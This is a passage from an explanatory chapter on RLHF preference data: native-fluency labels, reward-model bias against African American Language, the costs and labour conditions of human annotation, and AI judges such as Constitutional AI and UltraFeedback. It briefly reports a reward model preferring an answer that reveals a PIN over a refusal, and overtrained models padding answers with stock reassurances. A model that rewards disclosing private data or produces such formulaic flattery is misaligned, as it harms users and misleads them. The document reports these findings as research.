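Even a little translated text seemed to reduce fluency. When the team translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian before the second stage, the final fluency score was 91.0 instead of 94.2. The quality of the translation mattered more. Models that imitated translated answers scored from 68.2 to 85.7, depending on the translation program, so better translation may narrow the gap further.

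The study covers only one language, which is fairly closely related to English. It also did not test direct preference optimization on translated pairs. That method trains on the translated answers themselves, so it might well cause similar problems.

### Judging whether an answer sounds native

The Norwegian model stayed fluent even though its training didn't reward fluency. If a model isn't fluent yet, its developer needs labels that measure how native its answers sound. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 preference pairs with such labels at Meta, in 47 language varieties that include Swahili, Marathi and four national varieties of English. Each prompt tests one of four qualities. The last column gives the accuracy of an AI judge that the team trained on these data to predict whether the first answer won, lost or tied.

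| Quality | What annotators assess | Example of a prompt | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammar, word choice, clarity and coherence | What would you change about your country's education system? | 66.5% |
| Tone | Whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | A user has felt stuck for weeks | 71.1% |
| Localised tone | Local expressions, politeness and cultural sensitivity | How do you politely ask for a second helping at a family gathering? | 65.1% |
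| Localised factuality | Whether the answer is accurate and complete about local matters | How might you help a host family prepare for a holiday? | 36.7% |

Whitehouse and colleagues wrote the prompts in English, with gaps for details such as the country or holiday, and had native speakers translate and complete them. They acknowledge that prompts written separately in each language would be more natural. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick wrote the answers directly in each language, and at least three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5.

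In a pilot on localised tone, the researchers could not agree reliably even when judging their own languages. They then made the prompts and criteria more specific and screened annotators with practice tests. In the five pilot languages, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%. Agreement in the final dataset is 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but about a fifth of the ratings for the same answer were still at least two points apart.

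MENLO's criteria for fluency cover more than whether text is grammatical and natural. An answer needs sophisticated word choices and varied sentences for full marks, and effective use of bullet points also counts in its favor. A high score may therefore partly reflect prose quality or presentation.

AI judges did much better when they saw both answers together. GPT-4.1 predicted the outcome correctly 41.7% of the time when it rated answers one at a time and 59.2% when it rated them side by side. Detailed criteria added only about one point on average across the eight judges tested. The best trained judge, a version of Llama 4 Scout, reached 62.6%. A smaller judge did worse when trained only on English examples than when trained on all the languages.

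Whitehouse and colleagues describe their best judge as comparable to human annotators, but they base this on the agreement statistic, which can be high even for a poor judge. One small untrained model scored 0.76 on it but predicted the outcome correctly 33.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Accuracy also varied widely by language. A smaller trained judge was right 82.1% of the time in Turkish and 37.9% in Bengali. These figures are rough because there were fewer than 40 test pairs per language on average.

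The team also used the smaller judge as a generative reward model to tune Qwen3-4B, leaving out the prompts about local facts. Human raters in ten languages preferred the tuned model's answer in 55.7% of comparisons and the original's in 35.2%. The average human rating rose by 0.36 points, from 3.31 to 3.67. The Llama judge's ratings for the same languages rose by 0.86 points, and it preferred the original in only 9.6% of comparisons. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges reward a caricature of native style. The human ratings combine fluency with tone, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement was in the language itself.

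### Reward models and African American Language

Speakers of the same language can also disagree about what is grammatical. African American Language is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models score text in African American Language and in standard American English, which they call White Mainstream English.

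They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, leaving out code, and converted the prompts and answers into African American Language with a set of grammar and spelling rules. For instance, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They assumed that the better answer in each example was still better after the conversion.

All 17 reward models chose the better answer less often in the converted version. Accuracy fell by one to seven percentage points, with an average of four, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model correctly preferred a refusal when the text was in standard English, but in the converted version it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

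Mire and colleagues compared reward models' scores for the same answers in standard English and African American Language. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They also favoured standard English when the prompt was in African American Language. Training with such a reward model would push a chatbot to answer in standard English, however the user writes.

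However, the converted text may not be what speakers would write. In an earlier study, African American Language speakers rated the output of the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have penalised the text for sounding unnatural as well as for being in dialect. Another test used 2,365 texts by speakers, mostly tweets, that people had rewritten in standard English. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear preference. RM-Mistral-7B, the most accurate conventional reward model on English in WritingPreferenceBench, had the strongest preference for standard English on the converted text (1.03) but almost none on the human-written text (0.08).

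The second test has problems too, because tweets are unlike chatbot answers and the reward models had to score them without a prompt. Together, the results suggest that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar forms of English. They are weaker evidence that reward models give lower scores to the dialect as people actually write it. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in common preference datasets. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy, because such datasets contain little information about which answers speakers of the dialect prefer.

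### When a fluency label penalises a dialect

Standard English requires a verb in "What my partner iPhone PIN?", but African American Language allows speakers to leave it out. An annotator who marks the sentence as awkward is applying the rules of a different variety. If many annotators do this, a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to give the dialect low scores.

MENLO partly avoids this problem by naming the variety and recruiting annotators from the region where people speak it. Its fluency criteria penalise "improper regional variants", with "lift" and "elevator" as the example. That makes sense when the task is to write for readers in one country. But all four of MENLO's varieties of English are national, so an annotator judging US English could still mark correct African American Language as ungrammatical.

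Preferring an answer in standard English isn't always a bias against the user. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Other speakers may feel differently. But they all need the model to understand their questions, so lower accuracy on prompts in the dialect harms them whichever variety they want in the answer.

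Guidelines can tell annotators not to count dialect in the prompt as a mistake, and to judge the language of the answer by the variety the user asked for or would expect. The Norwegian annotators, for example, had a rule to expect Bokmål or Nynorsk, the country's two written standards, depending on the prompt. But someone who doesn't know a dialect can't reliably tell its grammar from a mistake, so the developer also has to find annotators who speak it.

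## What human labels cost and why good ones are scarce

To get annotators who speak a dialect or can tell vivid prose from flat prose, a developer has to find them and pay them to read. Wages are only part of the cost, and spending more doesn't always get better labels.

### From an hourly wage to the price of a pair

Suppose an annotator earns $30 an hour and takes 12 minutes to read a prompt and choose between two answers. Each judgement then costs $6. If three people judge every pair so that the developer can take a majority vote, each pair costs $18, and 10,000 pairs cost $180,000.

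Twelve minutes is a realistic time for comparing two stories, though far too long for comparing two sentences about why the sky is blue. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute. The two texts in a typical English pair from WritingPreferenceBench total about 1,750 words, so reading them once takes about seven minutes, and anyone judging style will want to reread some passages. Two answers of 2,000 words each would take about 17 minutes just to read. The pairs with the longest texts are therefore among the most expensive to label.

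The developer also pays for review, the vendor's margin and pairs that turn out to be unusable:

price per usable pair = (annotators × hours × hourly pay + review) / ((1 − vendor's share) × share of pairs kept)

Suppose a reviewer paid $40 an hour spends three minutes on each pair, which adds $2 and brings the cost to $20, and the vendor keeps 30% of what the developer pays. The review cost and the vendor's share are guesses. The share of pairs kept, 68%, comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, for which NVIDIA discarded 32% of its tasks. The developer then pays $20 / (0.70 × 0.68), or about $42, per usable pair. The discards alone raise the price by 47%.

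These figures look high compared with Lambert's estimate in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a piece of human preference data costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. The $18 pair includes three judgements at $6 each, which is within Lambert's range. At the same wage, a single judgement that takes only two minutes costs $1.

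Rankings can lower the price per pair further. One of OpenAI's nine-answer rankings yields 36 pairs, so if it takes half an hour at $30 an hour, each pair costs 42 cents. But the pairs reuse the same nine answers, so they contain much less information than 36 pairs collected separately. When OpenAI treated pairs from the same ranking as separate training examples, its reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

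### Buying a dataset

According to Lambert, a typical small purchase costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. That budget would buy 50,000 labels at $10 each, or about 12,000 usable pairs at $42 each.

The developer first has to find a vendor with available annotators. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, but they favour buyers with large budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead. The developer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches.

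The first weeks of a labeling contract are mainly for calibration. The developer checks the labels, clarifies the instructions, and usually discards a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the contract continues anyway, and annotators keep comparing answers from a model that its developers don't trust. Postponing the work is difficult because the vendor has already planned its annotators' next assignments.

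The model also changes while the labels are coming in. Meta's Llama 2 is the best-documented case, although the model is now old. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. To keep its data on-policy, Meta gathered new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. At $6 per judgement, all these comparisons would cost about $8.5 million. By contrast, HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 comparisons, and HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 after filtering.

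A developer without a working training pipeline can easily waste the whole purchase, because the data becomes outdated before anyone learns whether it helps. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data probably never makes it into a finished model, and treats this as a normal cost of the business. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data, which is partly why outsiders can inspect so little of it.

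### What more labels add

The value of each additional label falls as a dataset grows. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 points for doubling the size of the reward model.

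If that pattern held for the $18 pairs, going from 10,000 pairs to 20,000 would cost $180,000 and add 1.1 points, while going from 40,000 to 80,000 would cost $720,000 for the same gain. The rate surely differs for other tasks and for newer, larger models. Meta's reward models were still improving when it had collected over a million comparisons, so returns can shrink for a long time without reaching zero.

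More recent evidence suggests that the benefit of more labels depends on what they are meant to teach. For *WorldPM* (2025), researchers at Alibaba and their collaborators trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with deceptive flaws. The larger models also improved on questions with definite answers. But neither more data nor larger models consistently improved results on tests of subjective preferences. One possible reason is that forum users don't share the tastes of the few people or AI models that labelled those tests. Whatever the reason, buying more of the same labels looks like a poor way to teach a reward model to judge prose.

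Choosing pairs well can also matter more than adding them, as when UltraMix beat the larger TuluDPO on most benchmarks.

### What annotators earned in 2026

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Many of these jobs come through Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Moneywise found a Mercor listing for physicians at up to $250 an hour. In the Wired essay *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), the television writer Ruth Fowler recalls another screenwriter telling her that Mercor was paying writers $150 an hour.

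People without specialist knowledge earn less. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an undated job listing, offers $50–60 an hour, though applicants still need recent master's studies or a degree from a prestigious institution plus work experience. At the bottom of the market, Mercor cut the pay on a project for Meta from $21 an hour to $16 in November 2025. The work included tagging Instagram videos and, Business Insider reported, ranking the outputs of different models.

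The table shows what these rates would mean for the 12-minute comparison, before any overheads.

| Annotator | Hourly pay | One judgement | Three judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker on Mercor's Meta project | $16 | $3.20 | $9.60 |
| Mercor generalist | $50–60 | $10–12 | $30–36 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | $24 | $72 |
| Writer | $150 | $30 | $90 |
| Physicist | $170 | $34 | $102 |
| Physician | up to $250 | $50 | $150 |
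| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | $80 | $240 |

Ten thousand pairs would cost $96,000 at the lowest rate and $2.4 million with three attorneys labeling each pair. Few buyers would pay the higher amount. A buyer is more likely to hire attorneys only for questions about the law.

Advertised rates are a rough guide to what people earn. The highest ones attract attention, and rates for similar work vary widely between companies. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job site AITraining.jobs, compared median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents. They ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

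Hours also vary. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's New York Times article *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or less than two and a half hours at the generalist rate. Presumably some people work full days while many others wait for a task. In late 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor paid $1.5 million a day to a workforce of about the same size, so daily pay per contractor more than doubled in less than a year. Either contractors got more hours or Mercor's clients moved towards more expensive experts.

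### From comparing answers to writing rubrics

Much of the new money pays for tests of models' work written by professionals rather than for comparisons. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes the change. Training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded intelligent but made too many mistakes to rely on. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so AI companies began paying for similar tests for other kinds of work.

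These tests are rubrics. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, an ideal answer and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Other workers grade the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. Some clients want rubrics only for prompts their model can't yet handle, so the worker first has to find one that makes the model fail.

In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. Five of the ten criteria are "hard rules", including one that requires exactly five artifacts and another that requires the answer to convey a sense of intrigue. The other five are "principles", including clear organisation, engaging language and consistent style. Apart from the rule about intrigue, writing quality has a lower priority, much as it does in NVIDIA's guidelines for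 comparisons.

A rubric costs far more than a comparison. One retail expert in Dzieza's article at first had eight hours for each task, which would cost $440 at $55 an hour. Her target later fell to five hours and then to three and a half. But a developer can apply a rubric to every new answer to the same prompt, including answers from later models, while a comparison covers only two answers. If an AI judge uses a $440 rubric to grade 1,000 answers, the human labor costs 44 cents per answer.

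This saving depends on the expert being able to write down what makes an answer good. An accountant can list the figures a forecast must contain, but a novelist may recognise a good paragraph immediately and still struggle to write criteria that someone else can apply. On LongJudgeBench, rubrics helped AI judges much less with creative writing than with research reports. Comparisons may therefore remain useful for creative writing after developers have switched to rubrics for other tasks.

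### Work that stops without warning

Many of the people who produce this data don't know how long a project will last. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former freelance journalist called Katya in the article, enjoyed writing rubrics until Mercor paused her project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Fowler reports being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, with no explanation. Workers on Surge AI's platform often learn that they have lost their job only when they log in and find no tasks.

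Dzieza traces the interruptions partly to the way AI developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, then the project stops while the developer tests the effect on the model. The developer may next ask for a slightly different kind of data that takes longer to produce. The vendor's original quote is then too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. Later, the developer may want only organic chemists, or may switch to biology. Lambert describes the same cycle of batches from the buyer's side.

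Mercor removed thousands of people from the Meta project and invited them to do the same work for 24% less. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, but some people there kept working because they needed the money. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. By March 2026, workers had filed three class-action lawsuits accusing Mercor of wrongly treating them as independent contractors. If courts agree, vendors may have to pay for overtime and breaks, which would make human labels more expensive.

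These conditions probably affect the labels too. Several of Dzieza's interviewees describe racing to finish tasks before others took them, or working unpaid so that monitoring software would not show them exceeding the target time. Someone working under that pressure has little reason to reread two stories before choosing between them. Each dismissal also removes a person who had just learned the guidelines, so a vendor that keeps replacing workers has to keep repeating the kind of clarification and screening that raised agreement in HelpSteer2.

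### Too many applicants and too few experts

Vendors have plenty of applicants, but buyers lack people with the right skills in the week they need them. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three, and Scale AI, another large vendor, claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees signed up. Yet a vendor with thousands of graduates may still have few organic chemists, or few readers of Bengali who can follow a long set of instructions.

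About half a dozen AI developers buy human preference data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A team with $500,000 competes with them for the same annotators. Skilled annotators are also harder to find because vendors forbid workers to say which company they worked for or to describe their tasks in any detail. Annotators therefore can't easily prove their skill to the next employer, and each vendor has to test people again, often with an automated interview.

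Progress in AI also shrinks the pool of people who can supply useful labels. A linguist who had written three or four rubrics a week for a year struggled to complete one by late 2025, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. The pool must shrink for comparisons too, because almost anyone can choose between a correct answer and an obviously wrong one, but fewer people can choose well between two expert-level answers.

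Prose may be an exception to the shortage of expert labellers. Fowler and several of Dzieza's interviewees are professional writers who turned to labelling because their usual jobs had disappeared. Skilled readers are available, at least in English, and at $150 an hour they cost less than doctors or lawyers. If preference datasets contain few expert judgements of prose, the main reason is probably that developers rarely ask for them and find the results harder to check, rather than that writers are scarce.

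### How often people agree

When annotators disagree, the developer has to pay for more judgements per pair or accept less reliable labels. In each comparison below, people choosing at random would score roughly 50%.

| Task | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | Contractors with each other | about 73% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | Contractors with researchers | 77% |
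| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Open-ended conversation (Anthropic's early data) | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| Literary imitations (Chakrabarty and Dhillon) | Lay readers with each other | 54–61% |
| Literary imitations (Chakrabarty and Dhillon) | Experts with each other | 71–84% |

The percentages in the last two rows are converted from the study's agreement scores, assuming choices were split evenly. The studies also used different pairs of answers, and people agree more often when one answer is clearly worse, so small differences between rows mean little.

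A simple model shows what low agreement costs. Assume that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each annotator picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

agreement between two annotators = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of three such annotators is right 93% of the time. If agreement is 58%, as it was for a typical group of lay readers, each annotator is right 70% of the time and the majority of three is right 78% of the time. The developer then needs 13 annotators to reach 93%. At $6 per judgement, labelling a pair costs $78 instead of $18.

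Experts can cost less than lay readers in such cases. Experts who agree 77% of the time have a p of about 0.87, so one expert is about as reliable as the majority of seven lay readers. If each judgement takes 12 minutes, one from an expert writer paid $150 an hour costs $30, while seven from lay readers paid $30 an hour cost $42.

The calculation has an important limit, because it counts annotators as "right" when they agree with the settled view of their own group. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, experts preferred human writing to that of the prompted models, but lay readers did not. Adding lay readers would measure lay taste more precisely, but it would not reproduce the experts' choices. Where taste really is divided, there is no better answer for additional annotators to find.

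### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

Data vendors sell human judgement, so they forbid annotators to use AI, but some annotators use it anyway. When the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours per task, she switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt that they could not answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human.

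The measured rates of language model use come from general crowdwork, not from vendors' expert projects. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the wording of the summaries that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a larger follow-up study, the estimate was about 30% when the instructions didn't mention AI. It fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use AI or made it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants on the research platform Prolific, and about 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

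All these tasks involved writing, where a chatbot saves the most time. Cheating may be less common when annotators only choose between two answers, because choosing is quick once they have read both. But reading long answers, such as stories, is slow, and annotators can avoid it by pasting both into a chatbot. Rubrics and written explanations are at least as vulnerable to cheating as summaries. Current rates could be higher than these because chatbots have improved and far more people use them, or lower where vendors monitor their workers closely.

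When an annotator copies a chatbot's choice, the developer pays the human price for a label that would cost less than a cent to get directly from the chatbot. Copied labels also make the data unreliable for checking AI judges. Suppose an AI judge agrees with real human choices 65% of the time, but annotators secretly copied 30% of the "human" labels from that judge. The measured agreement would be 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 100% = 75.5%, which overstates the judge's agreement with humans by 10.5 percentage points.

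## How an AI judge produces preference labels

The developer sends the AI judge, a language model, the prompt, both answers and some criteria, then converts its reply into a label. The criteria usually resemble those in guidelines for human annotators, so AI labels also tend to depend mostly on whether an answer follows instructions and is accurate.

### One label, step by step

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's language model PaLM 2 choose between summaries of Reddit posts and between chatbot replies. Take the two explanations of why the sky is blue, where answer A describes how air scatters light and answer B is vague. Lee's procedure would label them like this:

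1. The developer writes instructions. A short version tells the model that it is an expert rater and asks which text is better. A long version also defines each criterion.
2. Below the instructions, the developer adds the user's prompt and the two answers, with A as number 1 and B as number 2.
3. The model writes a short comparison of the answers. This step is optional.
4. The text now ends with "Preferred Response=", so the next token should be "1" or "2". The developer looks up the probability of each. If "1" has 0.72 and "2" has 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens, A's share is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.
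5. The developer swaps the answers and repeats the process. Suppose A's share is 0.70 when it comes second.
6. The label is the average of the two shares, so A wins with a probability of 0.80.

The judge sees each pair in both orders because judges often favour an answer for its position. The smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest in 18%. If a judge always gave 0.90 to the first answer, answer A would get 0.90 when shown first and 0.10 when shown second. The label would be the average, 0.50, which correctly indicates that the judge had no real preference.

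A label of 0.80 also contains more information than a simple win for A. When the reward model trains on it, the penalty is:

−0.8 × log P(A preferred) − 0.2 × log P(B preferred)

The penalty is lowest when A scores 1.39 points above B, because that gap gives A an 80% chance of winning. If the label recorded only that A won, the penalty would keep falling as the gap grew, even if the two answers were close in quality.

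According to Lambert, developers now more often have the judge write out its reasoning and name a winner, then take the label from that text.

Developers can also ask for several verdicts and average them, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from 16 sampled explanations per pair, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% for a single verdict to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The drop probably came from the sampling method, because the single verdict used the model's most likely wording while the 16 used random sampling, and agreement fell further as the randomness increased. Four samples did about as well as 16.

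Averaging repeated labels from an AI judge also has limited benefit, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Asking three people therefore helps, but asking the same judge three times mostly repeats whatever bias it has.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their method starts with a list of written principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests, and the developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, which produces the preference labels, a judge model is given a conversation, two answers labelled "A" and "B", and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle is to choose the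 answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B" become the label.

Anthropic produced 182,831 labels this way, all judging harmlessness. It still used people to judge helpfulness, collecting 135,296 comparisons from them, and trained one reward model on both sets.

Bai's team found a small benefit from averaging five explanations, but the explanations usually named a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The team therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. A 98% preference became 60%, so the reward model had to learn a gap of 0.4 points instead of 3.9. Without the limit, the tuned models gave more extreme answers.

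Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and nearly as helpful. But with too much training, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. These phrases fit the principles that ask for friendly, respectful and thoughtful answers, but a reader would soon find them tiresome. Other principles warn against preachy or condescending answers. Bai and colleagues thought these warnings helped, though they did not measure the effect.

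### UltraFeedback's four ratings

To build a larger and more general dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw all four answers together, which helped it apply the same standard to each, and gave a reason for every rating.

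To train a reward model, Cui's team averaged each answer's four ratings. An answer rated 5, 5, 4 and 4 averages 4.5, so it is preferred to one rated 3, 5, 5 and 4, which averages 4.25. Truthfulness and honesty together make up half the average. Prose quality isn't rated separately, so it can affect the label only by influencing one of the four ratings.

The team also tried to stop the reward model from associating a writing style with quality. It included models of different sizes from the same family, so that answers in a similar style would vary in quality. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the dataset wasn't built to show which style readers prefer.

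A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four datasets. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain was on the three datasets whose training pairs were in the added data. On the fourth, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%.

### Scoring answers during training

Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback use AI labels to train a reward model, which goes out of date as the language model changes. Lee and colleagues tested a method that skips the reward model. At each training step, the judge rates every new answer from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward.

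Instead of taking the single most likely rating, they weighted each one by its probability. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.4 and 9 a probability of 0.1, the score is:

7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.6

People preferred the summaries of a model trained with a judge rating its answers during training to those of a model trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after a correction for length. Both models were trained using the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. The Norwegian fluency study also had its judge rate answers during training.

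A developer can also train the judge, by giving a generative reward model pairs that people have already labelled and rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the label. Its verdicts then reflect the priorities in those labels as well as those in its instructions. Meta, for example, trained its judge for the MENLO dataset on native speakers' ratings of fluency and tone. However, Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* that separate judge models are not widely used in published training recipes, because the leading general-purpose models already have extensive training in judging.

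### What the judges are told to value

| Method | Criteria in the instructions | Where writing appears |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Mostly harmlessness, with some mention of helpfulness, honesty and politeness | Tone only |
| RLAIF for summaries | Coherence, accuracy, coverage, overall quality | Under coherence |
| RLAIF for helpful dialogue | Helpfulness and honesty | Not mentioned |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Not mentioned |
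| Direct scoring of summaries | Quality | Not mentioned |

Lee's long instructions for summaries deliberately resemble guidelines for human annotators. They define a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand and free of English errors, but give understandability priority over grammar. NVIDIA's annotators had a similar rule to ignore small grammatical errors except in a tie.

If the instruction mentions only "quality", the judge relies on what it learned in training. For most current models, that includes preference data that already favours accuracy and following instructions.

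Criteria are much easier to change for an AI judge than for human annotators. A developer can add a sentence about voice or originality to the judge's prompt and relabel the whole dataset the same day, while a vendor would have to retrain its annotators. But the judge must be able to apply the new criterion, and general-purpose judges did little better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench.

### RLAIF compared with RLHF

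Lee and colleagues trained versions of the smallest PaLM 2 model on human labels and on AI labels for the same public pairs. The largest PaLM 2 model produced the AI labels. Human raters then compared the trained models' answers with each other and with those of the starting model, which had received only supervised fine-tuning. The figures in brackets are corrected for length because both kinds of training made the summaries longer.

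| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. The third task was replying to harmful prompts. Raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

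The models trained with AI labels did as well as those trained with human labels, even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On new pairs of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with people 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. In dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. As in RewardBench 2, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only imperfectly predicted the results of training.

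Lee and colleagues also compare their judge's 78% agreement with human labels to the 73–77% agreement between people on the same kind of summaries. This comparison favours the judge because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident.

Overall preferences may also not show differences in the writing. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference was not significant. If the pattern is real, it fits instructions that rank grammar below understanding.

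These results come from small models and short texts in 2023, and they are weak evidence about essays or stories. Lambert summarises later academic work as showing that AI preference data perform about as well as human data, but adds that leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 3 and several related models use both kinds of data. Amazon's 2026 recipe for Rufus-Air also uses an AI judge, for instruction following.

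### Which labelling choices matter

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *AIR* how the judge's instructions affect the trained model. They had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 0 to 9, then used the resulting preference pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 with direct preference optimization. Between runs, they changed only how the judge worked. Each trained model's score is its average over five benchmarks covering chat, reasoning, mathematics, code and other skills.

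| How the judge scored the answers | Average after training |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.0 |
| One answer at a time | 43.5 |
| Two answers together | 41.5 |
| Two together, with an explanation | 41.8 |
| Two together, with a description of each score level | 41.3 |
| Two together, with both | 41.2 |
| Two together, with an explanation and a checklist for each prompt | 40.3 |

Preference training of any kind helped far more than the choice of instructions did. The simplest instructions did best. Taking a single score did 1.9 points better than averaging five randomly sampled scores and 1.4 points better than weighting scores by their probability.

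He et al. conclude that detailed guidelines restrict the judge too much. But a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the checklists, so the result may only show that poor checklists do harm. The checklists also focused on whether an answer did everything the user asked, which would push the labels further towards instruction following.

The advantage of scoring one answer at a time may not hold elsewhere either. In MENLO, judges predicted people's choices much better when given both answers together. But MENLO measured agreement with people, while AIR measured benchmark results after training, and several of its benchmarks use AI judges.

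The choice of pairs mattered more than the instructions. Pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 led to results 9.35 points higher than pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. A gap of two or three points between the answers' scores led to results 5.42 points higher than a larger gap and 1.29 points higher than a one-point gap. Pairing an answer from the model being trained with one from another model also helped. However, results collapsed when the preferred answer always came from another model and the rejected one from the model being trained, perhaps because training then pushed the model away from everything it normally wrote.

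He and colleagues then combined the best choices to build a dataset of 14,000 pairs. Scoring answers one at a time added 1.78 points, choosing better pairs added 2.46, and choosing prompts on which different models scored similarly added 1.07.

In most of the best pairs in this study, neither answer was very bad. The preference in such pairs is more likely to depend on the quality of the writing, but none of the benchmarks measures prose quality separately, so it is unknown whether the trained models wrote any better.

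### The price of an AI label

AI companies charge for the tokens a model reads and, usually at a higher rate, for those it writes:

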